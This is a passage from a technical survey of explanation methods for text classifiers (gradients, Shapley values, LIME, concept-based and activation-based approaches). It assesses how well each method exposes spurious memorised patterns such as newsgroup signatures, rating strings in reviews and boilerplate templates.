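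Integrated gradients get round this by starting from a reference text x′, often a blank one, and adding up the gradients on a straight line from there to the actual text:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The resulting score for each word is its share of the difference in output between the reference and this text, which the plain gradient does not measure. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to that difference.

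| Method | "NNTP" | "Host" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank text | 1/2 | 1/2 |

LIME's scores for this classifier would be between 0 and 1/2, depending on how much weight LIME gives to copies that lack both words.

All of these methods calculate their scores correctly. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a classifier whose output is x₁x₂, so it needs both words. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of 1/2 when the reference text is blank. If the reference text already contains the first word, the first word scores 0 and the second scores 1. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, but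 a developer looking for a spurious pattern still needs to know which highlights to trust. Finding out requires experiments in which the pattern is known in advance.

### From single texts to a whole collection

A single explanation shows that "Host" mattered in one post, but a developer usually wants to know whether it matters in hundreds, which are too many to read individually. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which selects a few posts whose explanations together cover the most important words. It measures the importance of word j by the square root of Σ|Wᵢⱼ|, where Wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME score in text i.

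Because that sum grows with every text in which a word appears, very common words rise to the top. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, ran SP-LIME on a BERT classifier that assigned speeches in the Swedish parliament to the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The example it ranked first was explained mostly by words such as "är" ("is"), "det" ("the") and "som" ("as"). Their alternative collects the ten highest-scoring words from each correctly classified speech, separates them by party, and ranks each word by

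hⱼ = (1/mⱼ) Σ Wᵢⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of times the word occurs. Suppose "det" occurs 2,000 times with an average score of 0.005, and a signature word occurs 20 times with an average of 0.1. The sums are 10 and 2, so SP-LIME's measure puts "det" first. Dividing by the number of occurrences reverses the order, which suits a search for boilerplate that appears in only a small share of the texts. The drawback is that a high rank may depend on a handful of explanations, and Saynova and colleagues dropped words found in only one or two speeches.

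Their results include some signs of imperfect cleaning. The researchers had tried to blank out the names of people and parties, since mentioning an opponent reveals the speaker's side. But the second and third words for the Social Democrats were "moderatledda" ("Moderate-led") and "kd", the abbreviation of another party. The first was "överläggningen" ("the deliberation"), which sounds more like parliamentary procedure than policy and may come from a stock phrase in the transcripts.

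The method's last step can help settle such cases. It prints each listed word with its surrounding text, which in the published examples is twenty words on each side. If the surrounding text is nearly identical every time, the word belongs to a recurring passage. Saynova and colleagues designed this step to help social scientists interpret political terms, not to detect memorised text. They left a systematic test of the method's faithfulness to future work.

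Word scores can be averaged over many classifiers as well as many texts. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) repeated the training 100 times on a task with eight main kinds of writing and kept the words that the explanations selected often enough. The highest-scoring words for interactive discussion were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance in any one run, but it does not remove patterns present throughout the data. "Faq" and "forum" could be part of what makes a text a discussion or part of a website's standard menu, and the ranking would be the same either way.

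### Clusters of explanations

A ranked list also mixes words from unrelated patterns. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) separates the patterns by grouping texts with similar explanations. The method represents each text as a vector with one entry for every word in the classifier's vocabulary. The text's five highest-scoring words get their gradient scores, and all other entries are zero. A standard clustering algorithm then groups texts with similar vectors. Two reviews of different films, written in different styles, end up in the same cluster if the classifier relied on the same words in both.

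They applied this to 2,500 IMDB film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. Four of the five clusters had top words such as "terrible", "awful" and "boring". The fifth, with about 5% of the reviews, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained their own scores, such as "4/10". A search with fixed text patterns found such scores in at least 12% of all IMDB reviews and in 245 of the 2,500. In the fifth cluster, 98% of the reviews had a score, so anyone who opened it would have seen the pattern at once.

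However, the cluster contained only half of the 245 reviews. Most of the others had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words, which suggests either that the classifier relied less on the score in those reviews or that the gradients didn't capture its reliance. Clusters built without explanations did far worse. With vectors based on how strongly each word was associated with the predicted label, the best cluster had a precision of 12%. A digit such as "3" appears in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it is only weakly associated with either label on its own.

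The same study also found a genuine memorised template in a BERT classifier trained to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. A two-dimensional map of 10,000 explanations showed a tight cluster for harmless comments that all followed the form "redirect talk: {Title}". A program had written these comments, which make up almost 1% of the training set and more than 1% of the test set. Neither "redirect" nor "talk" was individually associated with harmless comments in the word-association vectors, so a ranked word list might well have missed the template.

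Ebert and colleagues say that the classifier "apparently" uses the template as a strong sign of harmlessness. They didn't test whether adding it to abusive comments would hide the abuse from the classifier. Either way, the comments containing the template weaken the data, because the classifier learns little about abuse from them and they raise its test score with easy cases.

They did intervene on another set of words, the ten with the highest average scores across all the toxic training comments. Inserting each word into 10,000 harmless comments raised the average probability of "toxic" by 0.41, compared with 0.31 for words chosen by their association with the label. Masking the words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, compared with 0.22. Averaged gradients were therefore better than counts from the data for identifying words that affected this classifier's output, at least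 among words linked to toxicity.

### Words inside the training examples

Sometimes a highlighted word makes sense only in light of the training data. Ebert and colleagues' classifier labelled the comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, with "ck" as the highest-scoring piece of text. The training comments with the most similar explanations contained swear words broken up with punctuation to avoid filters, and "ck" was a fragment of those words.

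Pezeshkpour and colleagues turned this kind of search into a method called training-feature attribution, which combines two older ideas, instance attribution and feature attribution. Instance attribution finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, but leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Feature attribution, which includes the gradient methods above, highlights words, but only in the text being classified. Training-feature attribution highlights words inside the influential training examples.

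One version starts from an influence score I(t, i), an estimate of how much training example i affected the prediction for test text t. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the words of the training example,

∇ₓᵢ I(t, i),

so the result measures how much each training word contributed to the example's influence. To search for a pattern, the program collects the highest-scoring word from each of the most and least influential examples and counts which words recur. Another version trains a small bag-of-words classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential and reads off its largest weights.

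Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the IMDB scores as a test case, with the same 100 test reviews and the BERT classifier described earlier, which they had trained on 5,000 reviews. Their three edits to the scores had changed 9%, 34% and 38% of the classifier's predictions. A method counted as detecting the pattern in a review if its top five words for that review included a number from 1 to 10.

Highlighting the test review itself worked in 64% of cases with gradients and 78% with integrated gradients. Training-feature attribution ranged more widely, depending on how the program chose the training reviews and the words within them:

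| Training reviews chosen by | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Bag-of-words classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the test review | 84% | 53% | 99% |
| Estimated influence | 98% | 78% | 48% |

A word-association score reached 20%, because one of the top five words in its single list for the whole training set was a number. The other methods were tried 100 times, each time on a review known to contain a rating. The association score may be weaker, but comparing 20% with 99% exaggerates the gap, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct.

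The spread within the table is more worrying, because someone searching for an unknown pattern would have to choose a version without knowing whether it would score closer to 99% or 48%. Results on another task don't help with the choice, because the versions ranked differently. In that task, a BERT classifier wrongly judged that one sentence followed from another because the two shared words. Similarity with integrated gradients, among the weakest versions on the film reviews, exposed the overlap best, at 80.9%. Influence with gradients fell from 98% to 37.9%.

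The researchers already knew the patterns in both of these experiments, but had to discover them in two others. On tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, they excluded known terms of abuse and used training-feature attribution to explain misclassified examples. It listed "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" changed the label in 33.3% of the tweets containing it, "@" in 10.5% and "!" in 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The classifier clearly responded to these items, though some of them are relevant to abuse.

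The other discovery was a sentence template in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training examples had the same form, "Is X the same as Y?". The researchers found this pattern by reading the influential examples side by side, and highlighting individual words would not have made it clear. When they rewrote the test questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23% of the predictions changed. The classifier seemed to respond to the form of the question rather than its meaning.

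Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the method's biggest caveat is that it needs a good validation set. The method explains predictions on particular texts, so the pattern has to appear in those texts or harm the predictions on them. A signature that appears in none of them is unlikely to show up in the results.

### What a highlight leaves out

A highlight marks where a word is without identifying the kind of cue it belongs to, and the same word can belong to a genuine cue or a spurious one. "Posting" looks odd in the explanation of an atheism prediction only to someone who knows about newsgroup headers. In the tweets, "white" and "trash" appear as separate items, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat them as seemingly irrelevant. The words may well come from the insult "white trash", in which case the classifier was partly right to use them.

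Word-level explanations can also lose a word's position. LIME in its usual form works with the distinct words of a text, so deleting "Posting" removes it from both the header and the body, and the two uses share a score. Ebert and colleagues' vectors also ignore word order, and they note that their method can't detect patterns that depend on order, position or length. This is a considerable gap when the pattern is a fixed passage that always appears at the top or bottom of a document.

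Word-by-word scoring understates the importance of long passages the most. Suppose a classifier's output for the medical group is 0.9 if any word of a 20-word signature is present, plus 0.1 if the post contains "doctor". In a post with the full signature and "doctor", "doctor" has a Shapley value of 0.1 and each signature word has 0.045, so "doctor" ranks first, even though the signature would get 0.9 if scored as a single unit. A list of the top six words would show "doctor" and five arbitrary signature words, perhaps including "chastity" and "intellect", without showing that those five belong together. The scores would be the same if the classifier added the 0.9 only when all 20 words were present.

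## Explanations that score groups of words and passages

A concept-level explanation gives a single score to a group of words or passages that a person can name, such as "the signature". This keeps a 20-word signature from appearing as 20 unimportant words. Choosing the groups is difficult, and a poor choice can hide a pattern as thoroughly as scoring single words does.

### Ten words, two classifiers

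Suppose a post has 100 different words, ten of which make up a signature, and two classifiers use only those ten words. The first outputs 1 if any of the ten are present, and the second outputs 1 only if all ten are. Otherwise, both output 0.

| Measure | Any word is enough | All ten are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting one signature word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each signature word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
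| LIME score of each signature word | about 0.006 | about 0.08 |
| Effect of deleting the whole signature | 1 | 1 |

The any-word classifier works like the earlier one that needed only "NNTP" or "Host". The first signature word added changes the output, so the ten words share the credit equally. They also share it equally under the all-ten classifier, where the last signature word added changes the output.

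Methods that sample incomplete copies of a text provide information about the signature only if the output differs between copies. If a method drops each word independently with probability one half, all ten signature words are missing from (1/2)¹⁰ of the copies, or 1 in 1,024, and a run of 1,000 copies has a 38% chance of containing no such copy. The all-ten classifier has the opposite problem, since only 1 copy in 1,024 keeps the full signature.

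LIME avoids this with a different sampling rule. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* sets out, it first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then chooses which ones. Some copies therefore lose almost everything. The chance that all ten signature words vanish is

(1/d) Σ C(s, 10)/C(d, 10) = (d + 1)/(11d),

where s is the number of words removed and C(s, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten of them. For d = 100 this is 9.2%, almost a hundred times the rate under independent deletion. The chance that all ten remain is (d − 10)/(11d), or 8.2%.

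But copies with no signature words have usually lost most of the post, so LIME gives them little weight. With the default settings (which use 2σ² instead of σ² in the earlier weight formula), these copies carry about 0.5% of the total weight, while copies with the full signature carry about 16%. That is why the LIME scores in the table differ so much between the two classifiers. If the any-word classifier also responded slightly to "headache", with a LIME score of 0.02, that word would rank above every word of the signature, even though the signature alone decides the label.

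Rankings of signature words are also unstable. The words always appear together in the training data, so the data don't determine how a classifier should divide the weight among them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such interchangeable features can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across retraining. It proposes averaging the scores over many models and allowing ties within a group.

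### One score for a passage

There are two ways to score a group, and Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, compare them. One is to add up the Shapley values of its words. The other, the group Shapley value, treats the whole group as one participant:

φ(B) = Σ [|T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g!] · [v(T ∪ B) − v(T)].

Here g is the number of groups, T runs over all sets of the other groups, and v(T) is the output when the text contains only the groups in T. The program keeps or removes each group as a whole, so exact calculation is possible for short lists of groups. For example, 12 groups need only 2¹², or 4,096, outputs.

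The two scores can differ considerably. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a post contains any of the ten signature words or the word "doctor". The eleven words are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. Adding the word values gives the signature 10/11 and "doctor" 1/11. If the signature is instead scored as a single group, it and "doctor" get 1/2 each, which seems right because either is sufficient without the other. Lengthening the signature to 20 words would raise its summed score to 20/21 but leave its group score at 1/2.

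Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in credit scoring. When they recorded the same late payments in a different but equivalent pair of columns, the summed Shapley values could change, but the group values did not. Their examples are all financial, but the finding also applies to text, where the length of a signature does not indicate how much the classifier relies on it. If a developer also wants scores for individual words, the Owen value divides the group's score among them. In the signature example, each word gets 0.05.

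A group score can't distinguish a classifier that needs all ten words of a signature to recognise it from one that needs only one of them, because deleting the whole signature has the same effect on both. The two classifiers need different repairs. Removing only the sender's name would stop the first from recognising the signature, but the second would still recognise the other nine words. Once a group score has identified the passage, deleting single words from it can distinguish the two cases.

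### Sentences

Sentences are the easiest groups to form because standard software can find them. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentence scores with word scores on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. Their direct method uses SHAP to drop whole sentences, while their indirect method uses it to score words and then adds up the scores in each sentence.

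Each classifier was trained twice from different random starting points, and the two versions' explanations were compared. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for both versions in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of words was never identical. Across all models and collections, sentence explanations matched more closely than word explanations in eight of twelve comparisons. The four exceptions were all on the Wikipedia articles, where the task was to detect promotional writing.

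Another test compared each trained classifier with an untrained one. A good explanation should differ between the two, and sentence explanations changed more than word explanations in ten of twelve comparisons. The small number of sentences in a text weakens this evidence. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs have nothing in common 54% of the time, so the median overlap is zero. Two random quarters of a few hundred words overlap by about 14%. The difference between the number of sentences and the number of words could therefore produce a gap of 14 points by itself. The gap for BERT on film reviews was 17 points.

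Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text. When they scored sentences directly, by deleting whole sentences, the top sentences varied less between runs than the top words for every model and dataset. When they scored sentences indirectly, by adding up word scores, the sentences often varied more than the words. Deleting whole passages is therefore a better way to score them than adding up word scores.

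Sentence splitters are designed for prose, not signatures. In Gordon Banks's signature, the quotation about skepticism would probably form a sentence, but the software might attach his name and e-mail address to it, to the last line of the post or to neither. If the signature is split into two units, the any-word classifier causes the same problem as before, because deleting either unit has no effect and each gets half the credit. A one-sentence quotation from an earlier post is less of a problem, but a longer one is split into several units that the explanation doesn't connect.

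### Phrases and repeated strings

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses smaller units. A parser breaks the text into a tree of phrases, and every phrase in the tree is a concept, so "the good soup" and "good" can both be scored. The method adds two layers to a neural classifier and trains them together with it. One layer scores the phrases in the text, and the other retrieves the five or ten phrases from the training data whose activations are most similar to those of the whole text.

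The additional layers did not harm accuracy. For example, RoBERTa labelled 95.1% of film-review sentences correctly with them and 94.8% without. But the classifier has to be trained with these layers, so the method cannot explain one that is already in use. It also scores phrases by comparing activations rather than by running the classifier on the text without the phrase. Rajagopal and colleagues evaluated the method on collections whose sentences average 10 to 23 words, which leaves little room for a signature.

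A parser would handle a quotation reasonably well because it has grammar, but would find little structure in a name followed by an e-mail address. The retrieved phrases might be more helpful here than the scores. If those phrases included several near-identical fragments of one quotation from different training posts, a reader would see at once that the passage recurs.

A program could also form groups from repeated text by listing every run of, say, eight words that appears in several training texts, joining the runs that overlap, and treating each resulting passage as a unit. This would keep a signature's name, address and quotation together as long as they always appear together. It would miss short templates such as "redirect talk", and quotations whose lines begin with different symbols in different replies. CorEx, which groups words that occur together, would tolerate such variation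 better but lose word order. None of the methods discussed here builds its explanations from repeated strings, although doing so would suit memorised patterns, which are themselves repeated strings.

### Keywords clustered during training

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, leave the grouping to the classifier. Their Abstraction-Aggregation Network has an encoder, such as BERT, which turns each word t into a vector hₜ. Ten attention units then weigh the words. Unit k gives word t the weight

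αₖₜ = exp(gₖ · hₜ) / Σ exp(gₖ · hᵤ),

where gₖ is a vector that the unit learns in training and the sum runs over all words u in the document. A unit therefore concentrates on words whose vectors resemble its own, and the weighted average of the word vectors is its summary of the document. One more attention unit weighs the ten summaries and combines them, and the classifier chooses a label from the result.

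Each of the ten units counts as a concept. Training penalises units for attending to the same words and randomly switches off some of the final weights. Without this random switching, one unit took 82% of the weight for sports articles. The method describes a concept by adding up the attention its unit gave each word in training documents with a given predicted label, and adjusting for how common the word is.

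Shi and colleagues trained the network on news articles in five categories, 10,000 from each. The BERT version labelled 92.1% of test articles correctly, compared with 92.3% for a version without the grouping. The third and fourth strongest words for business were "boston" and "massachusetts", behind "inc" and "corp". The researchers found that many business articles in the data came from *The Boston Globe*.

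One of Shi and colleagues' examples is an article about an investment firm that ends with a notice that the full story is available to bostonglobe.com subscribers. The strongest concept for this article had "com" and "boston" as its top words. The firm and its advertising agency are also from Boston, so not every mention of the city is boilerplate. Shi and colleagues did not delete the notice and rerun the classifier, so it is unclear how much the label depended on the notice.

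More importantly, the clusters did not isolate the notice. One cluster grouped "boston" with "inc" and "corp", and another grouped it with "detroit" and "tokyo". Shi and colleagues call these clusters corporations and locations, and both sound like sensible evidence for a business article. "Boston" looked more suspicious in the plain list of words, where it was not grouped with related words that made it seem relevant.

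Clustering will probably scatter other memorised patterns too, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, whether or not they come from the same passage. The name in a signature would fall in a cluster of names, and the address in a cluster of internet terms. The words of a recurring quotation would also be split up by meaning.

To check that the keywords mattered, Shi and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier from them, and it agreed with the BERT version on 84.4% of test articles. Much of that agreement would occur even if the two classifiers relied on completely different words. The BERT version was right on 92% of the articles, and Shi and colleagues' error rates imply that the naive Bayes classifier was right on 80% to 83%, so the two had to agree on at least 72%.

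### Topics named by a language model

A language model can also propose the concepts in plain English. Text Bottleneck Models, a 2023 design, do this for tasks such as judging restaurant reviews, where typical concepts are "service" and "food quality". According to *ClinStructor* (2025), each round of the procedure trains a simple model on the current concepts, then shows the language model the examples with the largest errors so that it can suggest more concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method needs several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the original tests to about 250 texts per collection.

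In principle, the rounds could uncover a signature. A simple model imitating a classifier that relies on the signature would make its largest errors on texts whose signature and content point to different labels, and the language model would receive those texts. But such texts are rare in the usual collection, because the signature and the content nearly always agree. A language model instructed to look for aspects of service or plot may also not mention an e-mail address.

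UnCLE, a framework that Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) present in *Beyond Attribution*, combines concepts of this kind with existing explanation methods. It needs only the classifier's output. For text it works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts a list of concepts from the text. For one film review the list has four entries, which describe the review as a professional critic might.
2. The program draws random lists of ones and zeros, one digit per concept. For each list, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a sentence that has the concepts marked 1 and lacks those marked 0.
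3. The classifier labels the new sentences, and a standard method fits an explanation to the ones and zeros instead of to words.

The form of the explanation depends on the method used in the last step. LIME and Kernel SHAP give each concept a score. Anchors looks for a rule under which the label stays the same, such as "if the review praises the acting, the classifier calls it positive". LORE fits a decision tree and uses it to find both rules of this kind and changes that would reverse the label.

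### How well UnCLE performs

The second step works only if the language model follows its instructions. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of four collections and had DeepSeek-V3 write ten versions of each. The new sentences met the requirements 97.5% and 98.1% of the time on two collections with human-labelled names of people, places and organisations. The rates were 97.7% on film reviews and 94.7% on fake news, where GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and checked the result. Liu and colleagues report an average of 96.8% for their perturbation models, which include an image generator. These rates measure whether the requested concepts are present or absent, not whether the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

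The paper then compares each explanation method with and without UnCLE and reports an average improvement in fidelity of 56.8%. Fidelity is how well an explanation describes the classifier's behaviour on altered inputs. The figure pools four explanation methods and 14 combinations of classifier and data. Only four of those combinations involve text (BERT and DeepSeek-V3, each on film reviews and fake news). The paper does not show how it combines measures with different units.

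With concepts instead of words, Anchors' rules applied to 11.2 percentage points more of the altered inputs on average, and were right 13.0 points more often when they applied. For LORE, the gains were 9.5 and 10.6 points. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the researchers removed the highest-scoring units and measured how far the predicted label's probability fell. Using concepts increased the fall by 16.4 points for LIME and 15.1 points for Kernel SHAP. Some of that gain may come from the size of the units, since removing a quarter of a text's concepts can change much more of it than removing a quarter of its words.

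Liu and colleagues also compared UnCLE with two other concept-based methods for text, the Text Bottleneck Model and LACOAT, which takes its concepts from a model's activations. They counted how often an explanation correctly predicted whether the classifier would give a rewritten text the same label.

| Classifier and data | Text Bottleneck Model | LACOAT | Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | All UnCLE explanations together |
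|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 82.4% | 73.4% | 86.3% | 92.6% |
| BERT, fake news | 81.4% | 75.2% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, film reviews | 78.3% | 65.8% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 75.4% | 66.7% | 82.3% | 87.3% |

UnCLE leads consistently, but the test favours it because the test texts vary by concept, like the texts UnCLE learns from. The comparison with word-level methods was stricter in this respect because it used inputs with changes to individual features.

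None of these experiments included a planted signature or any other known spurious pattern. They show that UnCLE describes a classifier's response to topics better than rival methods do, but not that it helps a developer find boilerplate.

### When the groups miss the pattern

Grouping helps only if the groups match what the classifier uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for functions that add up products of features, where a product counts only if all its features are present. The all-ten classifier is the simplest case. If each signature word has a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 0.9 for a text with nine of the words, but the classifier outputs 0. The paper proves that for some functions of this type, every set of single-feature scores has at least some minimum total error, and in its calculations that minimum grew rapidly with the number of features. It also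 proves that groups can reduce the error to zero if each group matches one of the products. Errors remain if the groups do not match the products or there are too few groups.

A group can be too large as well as too small. If a program treats the last paragraph and the signature as one unit, the unit gets a high score, and a reader will naturally attribute that score to the paragraph's advice about headache drugs. Scoring the same text with several groupings is a reasonable precaution. If the score stays just as high when the unit shrinks to its last three lines, the advice did not cause it.

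A list of topics may have no entry for the signature at all, which is a more serious problem. If the any-word classifier receives a medical post, for example, UnCLE's concepts might be "describes symptoms" and "recommends a drug". The prompt that Liu and colleagues published specifies a single sentence of 5 to 20 words. A rewritten post of that length would almost certainly lack the signature, so the classifier would output 0 for every version, whichever concepts it contained. Both concepts would score zero, and the explanation would not show the reason for the original label.

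The result can be worse if some rewrites keep the signature. Suppose the language model keeps it in 80% of the versions that describe symptoms and in 30% of those that don't, perhaps because the signature seems out of place in a post about something else. The classifier then outputs 1 for 80% of the first set and 30% of the second. "Describes symptoms" gets a score of 0.5, so the explanation would show a good reason for the classifier's output, although the classifier ignores symptoms and relies on the signature.

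Liu and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts by removing some at random, and UnCLE was more robust than the other concept-based methods. But they ran both this test and their user study on images. Random removal is also a milder test than the case that matters here, where the missing concept decides the label.

A developer can check for a missing concept by having the language model rewrite a text while keeping every listed concept. If the classifier's output changes substantially, the classifier depends on something outside the list. Comparing the two texts may then quickly reveal what it is. Adding "signature", "header" and "quoted text" to every list by hand is also sensible, although it covers only the patterns that someone has thought of.

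### When the rewrite changes too much

Fluent rewriting can mislead even with a complete list, because language models also make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this in reward models, which score the responses of language models. They told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment. It nearly always corrected the spelling too, so a simple before-and-after comparison measured the combined effect of sentiment and spelling.

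Their remedy is to change the attribute, change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original. Both versions have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out on average. This works only if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute.

Rewriting twice would solve only part of the problem with signatures. If the first rewrite drops the signature, the second cannot restore it, so neither of the posts being compared has one. The comparison then no longer attributes the signature's effect to a topic, but it doesn't reveal that effect either. Making "has a signature" the attribute would not help much, because a language model would probably write a new signature, and a classifier that has memorised Banks's quotation might not respond to it.

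When the passage is an exact string, it is safer to delete it with a program that leaves every other character unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, warns against deletion tests for large language models, partly because unnatural text can make a model behave unusually, for example by refusing to answer. This criticism is fair for LIME's copies, which are missing many of their words, but it hardly applies to a newsgroup post with its signature removed, since many people posted without one.

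## Concepts found in the classifier's internal activations

Any information a neural classifier uses to choose a label, such as the words of a signature, must pass through its activations. Methods for finding concepts there don't need a language model to rewrite the text or a rule for dividing it into passages. Most of them treat a concept as a direction. If a layer represents a text by 768 numbers, a direction is another list of 768 numbers. The dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the text expresses the concept. A direction can mislead if it stands for something other than its name suggests, or if it carries information that the classifier computes but never uses.

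### Concepts that the analyst supplies

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is a 2018 method designed for image classifiers. Someone who suspects that a text classifier relies on a signature could apply it as follows:

1. Collect texts that contain the signature and a set of random texts.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights form the concept activation vector, v, which points towards the texts with the signature.
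4. Take a large set of ordinary texts and calculate how quickly the score for a label would rise if each text's activations moved slightly in the direction of v.

For a text x with activations a(x), the result of the last step is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where h is the rest of the classifier, from that layer to the score for the label. The original TCAV score is the fraction of texts for which S(x) is positive. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, call this the direction score and add a magnitude score:

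(1/|X|) Σ max(S(x), 0),

where X is the set of ordinary texts. Suppose S(x) is 0.01 for every text in one classifier and 0.2 for every text in another. Both have a direction score of 1, but their magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.2. The direction score alone can't separate a concept that nudges the label from one that dominates it.

The program repeats the procedure with different samples of the concept texts. It then compares the scores with those for vectors built from random texts, because any direction will raise the label's score for some inputs.

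### Negative emotion and abuse

Nejadgholi and colleagues used these scores to compare three publicly available RoBERTa classifiers for abusive language, named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. The concept they tested was the description of a protected group with words of anger or disgust. Such words are good evidence of abuse but not proof of it. For example, "You have to stop calling [a group] disgusting" contains such a word but is a protest against abuse. A classifier that labels every sentence with the concept as abusive treats the concept as sufficient for abuse.

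The researchers first measured this without any explanation method. They took 140 hateful and 140 harmless sentences with the concept from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences, and calculated each classifier's accuracy at every possible cutoff between 0 and 1. Their measure of false sufficiency is one minus the area under that curve. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, it simplifies to

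1/2 − (p̄ₕ − p̄ₙ)/2,

where p̄ₕ and p̄ₙ are the average probabilities of abuse that the classifier gives to the hateful and the harmless sentences. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. TweetEval therefore gave the two kinds of sentence the same average probability, while the others separated them by only 0.20 and 0.18. The formula would also give 0.50 to a classifier that called everything harmless. Here, however, all three labelled most sentences of both kinds abusive over a wide range of cutoffs.

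For TCAV, the researchers built concept examples from the template "[group] are [emotion word]" and used 2,000 tweets as the ordinary texts. The direction score was 1.00 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval. The magnitude for TweetEval was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random vectors. The magnitude for Jigsaw was 0.04, which was no higher than random. TCAV therefore identified the same classifier as the test sentences had.

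A second experiment, with groups such as teachers and football players, treated four emotions separately. Each cell gives the false sufficiency on test sentences, followed by the TCAV magnitude.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
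| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

Both measures rank TweetEval worst, but they rank the other two classifiers in opposite orders for all four emotions. For anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences, but its magnitude was about an eighth of TweetEval's. Nejadgholi and colleagues nonetheless consider the two measures consistent. The mismatch may be partly due to the test sentences, which came from only ten templates per emotion. Even so, a low magnitude is weak evidence that a classifier doesn't have the problem, and the researchers warn against using the scores as absolute measures.

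### Accurate vectors for the wrong concept

A concept activation vector represents whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept the analyst had in mind. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each kind, say horses, they trained a vector on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without a horse that the vector wrongly identified as having one, and trained a second vector to separate these from other images without horses.

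The second vector was made from examples that contained no horses. Across the 148 objects, vectors made this way still detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary vectors and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between an object's two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Much of the ordinary vectors' accuracy must therefore have come from things that tend to accompany the object, such as its usual background.

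This experiment used images, but the cause also applies to text. ResNet50's activations have far more dimensions than there were training images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training. Nejadgholi and colleagues trained each vector on 50 concept texts and 200 random ones. RoBERTa represents a text with at least 768 numbers, so a linear classifier could almost certainly separate those 250 texts perfectly, whatever the concept.

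The concept examples were short sentences built on one template, while the random examples were tweets, so the vector may partly represent short, plain statements about groups of people. Neutral sentences on the same template, such as "[group] are tall", would have made a stricter comparison.

The same problem can arise when looking for a signature. A vector that separates Gordon Banks's posts from random ones could represent medicine rather than his signature. Pairing each post with a copy that lacks the signature would give better examples. It would also help to add the signature to posts from other groups and pair them with the unsigned versions.

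### Concepts without a suspect

TCAV can only test for patterns the analyst has already thought of. Yeh, Kim and colleagues instead search for a small set of directions that together account for the classifier's predictions (*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). They also argue that several concepts can have high TCAV scores and still explain little of the classifier's behaviour.

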